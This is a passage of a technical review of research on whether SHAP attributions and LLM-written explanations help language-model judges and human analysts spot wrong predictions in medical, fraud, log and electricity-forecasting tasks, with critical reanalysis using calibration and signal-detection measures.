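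An older design avoids much of the copying problem. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (2023) describes a method that uses a small proxy model to compute attributions for the worked examples in the prompt. For each example, the method picks the words that contributed most to the correct label and presents them as a rationale. The language model gets no attributions for the new case it judges, so it can't copy the proxy's answer, but it can still learn from the examples what kind of evidence matters. The method was designed for text but could also be used with tables.

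### What the model lists and what moves its answer

Dasula and colleagues compared Qwen's own lists of the five most important features with XGBoost's by means of an Attribution Disagreement Score:

$$\text{ADS}=1-\tau$$

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two lists of three features are the same except that the first two are swapped, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, and the score is 0.67. Identical lists score 0 and exactly reversed ones score 2. A feature that appears in only one list counts as sixth in the other. Two lists with no feature in common therefore score about 1.7 (with the usual correction for ties), so a high score mostly means that the lists contain different features.

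| Qwen received | ADS | Same top feature | Same direction for shared features | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 1.54 | 2% | 60% | 0.856 |
| Attributions | 0.88 | 38% | 99.9% | 0.856 |
| Examples | 1.40 | 1% | 44% | 0.937 |
| Examples and attributions | 0.38 | 82% | 100% | 0.939 |

The lists and the answers changed almost independently. The examples raised accuracy by 19 points but barely brought the lists closer to XGBoost's. Attributions without examples brought the lists much closer but raised accuracy by only 3 points, which is the shallow adoption described earlier.

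The examples alone lowered the score by 0.14 and the attributions alone by 0.66, but together they lowered it by 1.16, more than the sum. Dasula and colleagues also take this as a sign that the two address separate gaps in Qwen's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the examples may just have made Qwen better at following the format, since XGBoost's five features were in the prompt and a low score shows that Qwen repeated them in its lists. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the two work together, since attributions added 7 points with examples and 3 without.

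Such lists may also not describe what influenced the answers. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* tested four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, including the same Qwen model, on predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance professionals' licences. The researchers computed SHAP values for each language model's own predictions, which is slow because each case takes about 440 runs of the model.

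They then asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on the classification, and compared the answer with the SHAP values. They counted the true effect as positive if the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Agreement, label only | Agreement, with a written reason |
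|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 29% |

Qwen did worse than guessing. The models were often wrong about the effects of even the three most important features. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses nearly the same method and treats such mismatches as a warning that a model's explanations may be unreliable.

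The result is harder to interpret because the models had to state a feature's effect on "the classification task", which isn't quite the same as its effect on their own answers. A model could have learned that high debts precede bankruptcy and still not use that knowledge when it judges a company. Prediction was also hard for the models, which ranked a random positive case above a random negative one between 53% and 64% of the time, averaged over the three tasks, where chance is 50%. However the mismatch is explained, these models' statements about features are poor evidence of how they decide.

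The same study gives a reason for supplying attributions. When the researchers compared the language models' SHAP values with those of a LightGBM classifier, the two agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 55% to 60% of the time, and their rankings of feature importance were almost unrelated. The language models were evidently not using the patterns LightGBM had learned from the data, so attributions from such a classifier could give a language model information it would not work out from the case alone.

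### Confidence that never changes

On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen rated its confidence at 0.856 on average without examples and about 0.94 with them, whether or not it received attributions. The ratings were no lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so no one could have used them to identify doubtful cases to send to a doctor.

The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For a model that always gives about the same confidence, this is roughly the difference between that confidence and its overall accuracy. With examples, Qwen's error was 0.937 − 0.683, or 0.254. Attributions lowered it to 0.202, but only because more answers were right, and Qwen's stated confidence was no more informative than before.

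Dasula and colleagues replaced it with a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether Qwen's answer is correct. Its inputs are the Attribution Disagreement Score, three simpler measures of how well the two lists match, each model's confidence, and the difference between the two confidences. They trained and tested the calibrator on answers Qwen gave when it was given examples but no attributions.

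| Estimate of Qwen's reliability | Calibration error | Ranks a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.254 | 53% |
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 55% |
| XGBoost calibrator | 0.080 | 71% |

The fall in calibration error is weak evidence that a calibrator is useful. A calibrator that gave every patient the same reliability of 68.3%, Qwen's overall accuracy, would have almost no calibration error, but it couldn't show which patients Qwen was more likely to be right about. Logistic regression comes close to giving every patient the same reliability. The 71% in the last row is the more important result. The XGBoost calibrator correctly predicted whether Qwen was right for 77% of patients, compared with 68% for always assuming that it was.

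It isn't clear how much of this is due to the attributions. The calibrator's inputs include XGBoost's confidence, and Qwen's accuracy varied with that confidence, so a calibrator without any attribution measures might do nearly as well. Dasula and colleagues did not report that comparison. The method seems to conflict with putting attributions in the prompt. When the prompt includes XGBoost's list, Qwen repeats most of it, and the disagreement the calibrator relies on largely disappears. A team that wanted to do both would have to get the language model's own list before giving it XGBoost's.

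Even a perfect way of choosing between the two models' answers would have reached only 85.3%, three points above XGBoost alone. A simple rule that chose by confidence gave no improvement.

### Fraud investigations

Results are worse in fraud detection, which is closer to anomaly detection. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built an investigation agent around Llama 3.3 70B. The agent could retrieve the transaction's details, the score and five largest SHAP values from an XGBoost classifier, the history of the accounts involved, and the distances to similar past cases with known outcomes. The classifier's inputs included an anomaly score (an autoencoder's reconstruction error), which could therefore receive an attribution.

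The test used 60 simulated mobile-money transactions that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave 43 correct decisions, and the agent made 39. The agent disagreed with the classifier on eight transactions and was wrong on six of them. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

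These figures also provide a rough version of the third control. The classifier was wrong about 17 of the 60 cases, and the agent corrected only 2 of them, even though it had the score, the attributions and plenty of other evidence.

The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases, each time for a bad reason. The classifier's score indicated fraud, but the agent answered "not fraud" because the transaction resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one. One case was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 with a score of 0.677. Its two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud, and the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence", but it wrongly decided that the withdrawal was legitimate. The agent gave a coherent rationale for all eight decisions and never used its option to refer a case to a person.

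Sharma's agent got the score and the attributions from the same tool and called that tool in every case. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agent would have performed without the attributions.

Feature importance can also help a language model indirectly, when it is used to choose which features go in the prompt. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) used a random forest to rank features across the whole dataset. They put only the top ten in the prompt, along with 20 similar past transactions and their outcomes, and left out the importance scores. The ranking was the same for every transaction, so it could not reveal the answer for any particular one.

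They also tried ten features chosen at random. The table shows the results on a set of real card transactions with hundreds of features. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Model | No past cases | Past cases, ten random features | Past cases, ten most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
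| Gemma 3 12B | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Choosing features by importance rather than at random clearly helped, although XGBoost still did better, at 0.73. Part of the gain probably came from better examples, because the system finds similar past transactions by comparing the selected features.

The copying problem also arises with those examples. Tan and colleagues found that Gemma relied heavily on how many of the retrieved transactions were fraudulent. In one simulated dataset with 13 frauds in the test sample, the retrieved cases were all fraudulent for 11 of the frauds and all legitimate for the other two. A judge can score well on that dataset by repeating the majority label, without examining the transaction.

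### Intrusions and logs

Anomaly-Agent, a system for spotting attacks on internet-connected devices, combines a language model with SHAP, other tools, retrieved knowledge and a memory of past decisions. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent*, it reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.89 on two datasets. Its false-alarm rate was below 4%, compared with 10% to 13% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with only generic prompts. It also detected 65% of attacks of previously unseen types.

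The abstract says the agent's performance benefits from SHAP. But the agent also differed from those two models in its tools, retrieved knowledge and memory, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in performance came from SHAP.

Other systems use attributions only after the decision. In *From Detection to Response* (2026), a neural network classifies network traffic, and the five most influential features then go into a language model's prompt so that its advice on countermeasures fits the attack. The method ranks features by the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the direction of each influence. If a language model were asked to check the classification, it could not use this list to identify the features that counted against that classification.

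*LogSemFuse* (Jabri, Ma and colleagues, 2026) detects anomalies in logs without using feature attributions. It combines four yes-or-no signals: the original detector's verdict, a match with event patterns typical of past anomalies, a match with rules that a language model wrote from groups of past anomalies, and a language model's own reading of the log. The combination recovered 98.8% of the anomalies that the original detectors had missed. Jabri and colleagues argue that feature attributions don't explain what a system was doing when it failed, which is what a log analyst needs to know. Their result suggests that other evidence can improve on a detector, but it doesn't show how that evidence compares with SHAP values.

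None of these fraud, intrusion and log studies isolates the effect of attributions on a language model's verdict. Lukassen and colleagues included a condition with SHAP values alone, but the task was judging electricity forecasts.

The models are a further limitation, since Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024 and Qwen is small by current standards. A stronger model might use attributions better, or it might judge well enough from the case alone that they add nothing.

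In *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, Dou and Cao (2026) gave a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, a fraud classifier's files and the transaction data, and asked why a transaction's score differed from those of similar transactions. gpt-5.6-sol computed SHAP values in 475 of 900 runs without further guidance, and used them in all 900 with a prescribed procedure.

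The procedure takes each feature's attribution in the case at hand and subtracts its average attribution among ten similar transactions with clearly different scores. In one example, the amount had the largest SHAP value, and the unguided model named it as the strongest reason for the high score. But the amount had also raised the scores of the similar transactions, so it couldn't explain why this score differed from theirs. The customer's average spending over the past day and week explained more of the difference. This is a better use of attributions than reading down the list, and an analyst comparing two alerts could do the same. Dou and Cao measured whether the model followed the procedure and whether its claims matched the recorded evidence, but the model never had to decide whether a transaction was fraudulent.

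## Do written explanations help a language model spot unreliable predictions?

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues gave LLM judges a forecast and its SHAP values, either with or without a written narrative, so any difference in the judgements comes from the narrative. One of the five tasks was to spot forecasts made from corrupted inputs. This is close to an alert reviewer's task of deciding whether to believe a model, although the model explained in the study isn't an anomaly detector.

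### Sixty weeks of electricity

The data come from the French household described earlier. XGBoost forecast each week's consumption from nine features: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. It learned from 140 weeks, in which consumption averaged 177.5 kWh a week, and then forecast the next 60 weeks with an average error of 20.55 kWh.

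GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative of up to 200 words about every forecast. Both models then acted as judges, reading their own narratives and each other's. The prompt described the judges as having a limited background in machine learning. They answered a question about the forecast and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments, all about the same 60 weeks.

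The researchers relied on their earlier study for evidence that such narratives read well. In the writing prompt, they asked why the model made its forecast and how much confidence a reader could place in it. For one week in November 2009, the model forecast that a household would use 175.44 kWh. GPT-4o's narrative correctly reports that the time of year raised the forecast and that consumption one week and six weeks earlier lowered it. It also says "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208.20 kWh, 33 more than forecast.

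That advice doesn't come from the attributions. GPT-4o based it on the forecasting model's overall error figures, which are the same for every week.

### Judging the size of an error

In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was: under 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 30%, or over 30%. They always saw the forecast and its nine features.

| Also in the prompt | Correct | Average confidence |
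|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Overall error figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and error figures | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| SHAP values, error figures and narrative | 39.2% | 3.92 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The judges were also bad at the task. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always chose that range would have scored 48.3%, higher than any accuracy in the table.

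Even the small drop in the last row may have nothing to do with the narratives' content. Some responses had no readable confidence rating, and usually no valid answer either, and all of them counted as wrong. This happened in 13 of 120 judgments without a narrative and 38 of 240 with one. Among the remaining judgments, accuracy was 46.7% without a narrative and 46.5% with one.

### Narratives about the wrong week

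The second experiment repeated the task with a placebo explanation. Some judges' prompts contained the narrative for the week in question, some contained a narrative about a different week (the placebo), and some contained no narrative. All the prompts included the SHAP values and error figures.

| Narrative | Correct | Average confidence | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
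| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| For this week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The first row repeats a condition from the previous experiment, with the same weeks, judges and information, but the score is 45.0% instead of 41.7%. The earlier run had 13 unreadable answers and this one had none, which is enough to explain the gap. A difference of three points between two conditions in these experiments therefore means very little.

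A narrative about the wrong week was hardly worse than one about the right week, which suggests that the judges made little use of the content of the narratives. Lukassen and colleagues go further and conclude that narratives inflate confidence because text is present, whatever it contains.

The evidence for the first half of that claim is mixed. In this experiment, the right narrative raised confidence significantly, though only by 0.14 points. In the first experiment, confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92, but most of that rise came from the SHAP values and error figures. The narrative added 0.11 points, which was not significant. In two later experiments, the judge also saw a narrative when making its decision, and neither found a significant effect on confidence.

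The evidence that content doesn't matter is weaker still. The wrong narrative's effect on confidence just missed significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between the right and wrong narratives wasn't significant either, which doesn't show that their effects were equal. Averaging the two judges also makes the narratives look more alike than they were for either judge. The right narrative raised DeepSeek-R1's confidence by 0.28 points and the wrong one by only 0.09, so content may well have affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with the right narrative and rose slightly with the wrong one.

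When the judges had the wrong narrative, they gave 15 judgments the maximum confidence score of 5, and only 2 of those were correct.

### Changed inputs and earlier narratives

A good explanation should help its reader predict what the model would do in a different situation. In the third experiment, the researchers changed the three features with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering a past week's consumption by 25%. The judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5% of the original. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time when they also had a narrative.

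A narrative had the best chance to help here, because a SHAP table doesn't contain the answer. In the November example, the table attributes +24.0 to the week of the year, which doesn't show what the forecast would be in August. A narrative that mentions winter heating could supply the missing step. Both judges were slightly more accurate with narratives, though the gain wasn't significant. Their confidence also became somewhat more informative. With a narrative, they were right 24% of the time at confidence 3 and 71% at confidence 5, compared with 41% and 56% without one.

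The fourth experiment tested whether readers learn anything lasting from narratives. The judges first saw five consecutive weeks with their forecasts, SHAP values, true consumption and the correct error band, and then judged the following week without a narrative. They answered 40.5% of the tests correctly when the five examples included narratives and 36.4% when they didn't. All of this gain came from DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy rose from 30.9% to 40.0%. Neighbouring tests shared four of their five examples, so the 55 tests provide less evidence than 55 independent tests would.

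Despite the paper's title, these four experiments don't show that narratives are useless. In three of them, the judges did slightly better with the right narrative. But the uncertainty is large. In the first experiment, the narrative could have halved the odds of a correct answer or raised them by almost half. Lukassen and colleagues would call an effect negligible only if their Bayesian analysis put 95% of the probability within a narrow range around zero. For the narratives, that figure was no higher than 35% in any experiment. It's fair to conclude that any benefit was too small for 60 weeks of data to reveal.

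### Corrupted inputs

In the last experiment, which had the clearest result, the researchers made a corrupted version of each week by replacing the past consumption figures. For cold-season weeks, they set the previous week's consumption to about 51 kWh, 20% below the lowest value on record. For warm-season weeks, they set it to about 328 kWh, 20% above the highest. They changed the six earlier weeks to match, ran XGBoost and SHAP again, and had new narratives written. The new attributions correctly described how the model had reached a forecast from false data.

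The judges had to mark each forecast as reliable or unreliable. The prompt defined "unreliable" as having inputs that look unusual or lie far from the training data. A forecast with ordinary inputs therefore counted as reliable even if it was badly wrong, and 19 of the 60 were off by 15% or more.

| Judge | Ordinary forecasts flagged, no narrative | Ordinary forecasts flagged, narrative | Corrupted forecasts flagged, no narrative | Corrupted forecasts flagged, narrative |
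|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 60 | 4 of 120 | 33 of 60 | 35 of 120 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 60 | 0 of 120 | 3 of 60 | 1 of 120 |
| Both | 5.0% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

GPT-4o accepted almost everything in every condition, so the halving of detection depends almost entirely on DeepSeek-R1.

Detection was poor even without narratives. A one-line program that compared last week's consumption with the lowest and highest values on record would have caught all 60 corrupted weeks. The judges' prompts didn't include those two values, although the SHAP base value of 177 kWh roughly indicated normal consumption.

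Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the writing model rationalised the false data by describing misleading attributions as if they made sense, and that the judge found these narratives convincing. They call it surprising that the writing model didn't use its general knowledge to warn the reader. This is less surprising for GPT-4o, because it identified only 3 of 60 corrupted weeks when asked directly.

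A simpler possibility is that the narrative swayed the judge by describing the forecast as reasonably trustworthy, without rationalising anything. The writing prompt called for advice on how far to trust the forecast, and the writer's main evidence was error figures measured on ordinary weeks. The experiment had no control that kept the explanation but left out the advice about trust, so it can't separate the two possibilities.

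### Discrimination or readiness to accept

The fall from 30% to 15% may mean that the narratives made it harder for the judges to tell corrupted forecasts from ordinary ones. Alternatively, the judges may have told them apart as well as before but become more reluctant to call any forecast unreliable.

Signal detection theory separates these. It assumes that every forecast arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the judge flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Corrupted forecasts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called sensitivity or *d*′ ("d-prime"). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas for *d*′ and for the threshold, or criterion, *c*:

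$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the share of corrupted forecasts that the judge flags, and *F* is the share of ordinary forecasts that it flags. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. A judge that can't tell corrupted forecasts from ordinary ones has a *d*′ of 0. A higher *c* means the judge needs stronger signs of corruption before it flags a forecast.

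Lukassen and colleagues don't report *d*′, but it follows from their counts:

| | Flags corrupted | Flags ordinary | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 30.0% | 5.0% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Narrative | 15.0% | 1.7% | 1.09 | 1.58 |

With narratives, the judges' ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones (sensitivity, or *d*′) barely changed, but their threshold for flagging a forecast as unreliable rose by half a standard deviation. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, *d*′ was 1.41 without narratives and 1.29 with them. GPT-4o flagged too few forecasts for a meaningful figure. The narratives seem mainly to have made the judges more likely to call any forecast "reliable".

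According to the paper's own statistical model, too, a narrative multiplied the odds of the answer "reliable" by about the same amount for ordinary forecasts (3.3) as for corrupted ones (3.1). If narratives worked by explaining away strange inputs, the effect should have been larger for the corrupted forecasts. The researchers emphasise a significant interaction, in which narratives improved accuracy on ordinary forecasts and reduced it on corrupted ones. A general shift towards "reliable" produces that pattern, because "reliable" is the right answer for ordinary forecasts and the wrong one for corrupted forecasts.

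Sensitivity held up even though the gap between the two flagging rates shrank from 25 points to 13. That gap shrinks whenever a judge flags less of everything, even if the judge can still tell the groups apart equally well. A judge that never flags anything has a gap of zero. By contrast, the invented reviewer at the start of this report, who accepted 90% of wrong outputs after reading the narratives, did become worse at discriminating, with *d*′ falling from 1.04 to 0.36.

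The calculation has two weaknesses. The judges flagged only ten ordinary forecasts in total, so the change in *d*′ could be about 0.6 in either direction, even if every judgment counts as independent. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies equally within both groups. Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* for three language models on factual questions and found clearly unequal variation. If the same inequality held here, a change of threshold alone would have left detection at about 18% to 22% instead of 15%, so the narratives may also have reduced discrimination somewhat.

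### The same shift in other judges

A larger study of a different task found the same pattern. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models decide whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. The explanations argued for the answer and didn't use feature attributions. When a plain justification was added, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. The threshold for accepting an answer fell in 12 of the 14 models, while the models' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations also made people accept more of a language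 model's answers, whether right or wrong.

The study's controls suggest that an explanation's content matters. Explanations with no content about the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 models much more likely to do so. These results don't directly contradict the placebo result, which concerned confidence in a numerical judgement. But a narrative about the wrong week doesn't fit the SHAP values beside it, and a careful judge ought to lose confidence after reading it.

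Newer models may be better at resisting misleading explanations. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so both are old by late 2026. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Luna's sensitivity improved, but it accepted more wrong answers on a second dataset. Nobody has repeated the electricity experiments with current models.

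### What a different threshold would fix

If the narratives mainly raised the judge's threshold for flagging a forecast, lowering it again would undo most of the harm. With a *d*′ of 1.09, a judge that reads narratives could catch 30% of corrupted forecasts while flagging about 5% of ordinary ones, as it did without them. One way to lower the threshold is to ask the judge for a suspicion score instead of a verdict and choose the cut-off using cases with known answers.

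That only restores a poor starting point. With the same ability to tell corrupted forecasts from ordinary ones, the judge would have to flag about 40% of the ordinary ones to catch 80% of the corrupted ones. Telling them apart more reliably requires better information, such as the normal range of each input, or a better model as the judge.

Telling the judge to be sceptical probably wouldn't provide this. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) studied a different decision, whether to refuse an unsafe request, and found that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Cai and colleagues tried warning judges and having them solve the problem themselves first, with limited and inconsistent results.

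Dong and colleagues show that a model's sensitivity (*d*′) and its readiness to say yes respond to different interventions. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. By adjusting a model's internal activity, they could make it readier to say yes without significantly changing its sensitivity. This improved accuracy in models that had been too cautious and reduced it in those that had been too permissive. Training on correct answers did raise sensitivity. Measuring *d*′ first can therefore help a team whose judge misses bad forecasts choose how to fix it.

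### Can an LLM judge check an explanation against the numbers?

No people took part in the electricity experiments, and there is limited evidence that LLM judges can stand in for people. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven models repeat a study in which people rated explanations and used them to predict an app's output. The best models reproduced 6 of the human study's 9 statistical results. All of them did worst on questions about confidence, so LLM judges' confidence ratings are a particularly poor guide to human confidence.

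Lukassen and colleagues cite that work as evidence that LLM judges are weak at checking numbers, but it didn't test that ability. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tested it in *TSQueryBench*. They generated 500 artificial time series and wrote three explanations for each: a correct one, one with the right pattern but numbers altered by up to 15%, and a wrong one. For example, if a series spiked by 451.5%, the altered explanation might give 470.4%. The models either picked the best of the three explanations or labelled a single explanation as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Guessing would be right a third of the time in both tasks.

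| Model | Picks the correct explanation | Labels one explanation correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41% | 35% |

Sivalingam and colleagues are too generous in concluding that LLMs can reliably judge whether explanations are correct. Their main reason is that the same models were much worse at writing correct explanations (13% to 38%). But two of the six models did about as well as guessing when they judged explanations, and the best was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The test also made the wrong explanations easier to spot, because they were wordy and hedged while the correct ones followed a fixed template.

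Judges do even worse when the prompt lacks the information they need to check an explanation. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate SHAP, LIME and other explanations for several qualities. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of 48 people (rank correlation 0.69). One quality was fidelity, or how closely an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's fidelity ratings with a test that removes the most important features and measures how far the model's output changes. The correlation was −0.13, so the ratings were no guide to the test result. GPT-5.4 saw the explanation and a description of the model but couldn't run it, so it could only judge whether the explanation looked right.

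The question put to the judge matters as much as the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of refusals under fixed rules, such as eligibility for public housing. One family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. An explanation that mentions only the assets is true, but a family that acts on it will be refused again.

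When GPT-6 Luna rated whether the reasons were correct, it gave 84% of such explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings ranked an explanation that would work above one that wouldn't only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would change the decision, it ranked the working explanation higher 97% of the time. On the same question, Gemma 4 31B did so 92% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. Finding out which judges could be trusted with this question required an exact check against the rules.

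## Do attribution charts help people who review alerts?

In the electricity experiments, the readers were language models. People who review alerts have mostly seen the attributions directly, as a bar chart or a short coloured list. A narrative takes more work to produce than a chart and can add errors, so it is only worth producing if it helps reviewers more than a chart does. Charts themselves may help little. At least four trials have compared people who saw a model's score and its attributions with people who saw only the score, and none showed a significant gain in accuracy. All four used ordinary classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

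### The newest trial

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the four studies and the largest to include professional reviewers. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of real financial transactions and of cases from four public datasets about credit, income and maternal health. They decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of SHAP values and short reason codes in words, so the study did not test the charts alone. Some cases came without any explanation, for comparison.

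The researchers tested eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they replace an absent feature. The table shows five of them. The figures for accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to no explanation, so 1 means no difference. Clarity is measured relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
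| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values from background cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background values, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the features still present | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions changed accuracy significantly, and their odds ratios average just under 1. No version reliably made reviews faster either, and filling gaps with zeros made the typical review 16% slower. Reviewers' confidence did rise, most of all with the last version in the table, the conditional attributions that Awasthi and colleagues proposed as a remedy for impossible cases. These may be sounder in theory, but they didn't make reviewers significantly more accurate here.

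Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, which is too strong. Three versions had odds ratios of about 1.5, but the usual version, which uses values from background cases, had an odds ratio of 1.11, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also warn of automation bias, which is close to what this report calls overreliance. Their evidence for it is indirect, because reviewers can feel surer without accepting more wrong scores, and they don't report how often reviewers accepted wrong scores. Reviewers did much worse on cases where the model's score was far from the truth, but this may be because they followed the score or because the same cases were hard for both them and the model.

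The usual technical tests of attributions did not predict how reviewers would judge them. Reviewers did not rate attributions as clearer when they scored well on tests that removed the top-ranked features. They were also less confident when a few features received most of the attribution, although designers usually assume that short explanations are easier to use.

### Three fraud analysts

Two earlier trials had far fewer people but measured some things that the 2026 trial left out. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three professional analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with a fraud score, and finally both with the six largest attributions, shown in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The attributions came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter,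 an older method for tree models. Half the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
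| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding attributions seems to have restored most of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant with any method. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points. The gain with SHAP was 8.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18 by a simple calculation, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

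The SHAP and LIME lists also differed in content, sharing 41% of their six features on average. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features across the trial, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. Analysts were less likely to agree that LIME helped them decide faster, perhaps because they kept seeing the same features.

### The same analysts, with money at stake

Three years later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the trial in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, using the same analysts and new transactions from the same retailer, 500 per condition. They objected that the earlier trial had an unrealistic share of fraud and treated every mistake as equally expensive. In the new trial, about 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and unsure analysts could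 pass a transaction to a senior colleague.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With the values the researchers chose, it is

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}+3\,V_{\text{fraud}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

*V* is the total dollar value of each group of transactions: legitimate ones that analysts blocked, frauds that they approved, and all legitimate ones. An approved fraud costs three times its value, because it brings fees and attracts more fraud. A blocked customer has a 50% chance of giving up on the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which would lose future business worth three times the sale. The expected cost of blocking a legitimate sale is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value.

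Suppose an analyst approves 100 transactions of $100 each without reading them, and 15 are frauds. The regret is $4,500 out of $34,000, or 13.2%, which is worse than the real analysts' regret in any condition. But the analyst is right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition, so accuracy alone would make approving everything unread look like the best policy.

Two more conditions were placebos. One showed six features picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant features such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

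| Added to the data | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
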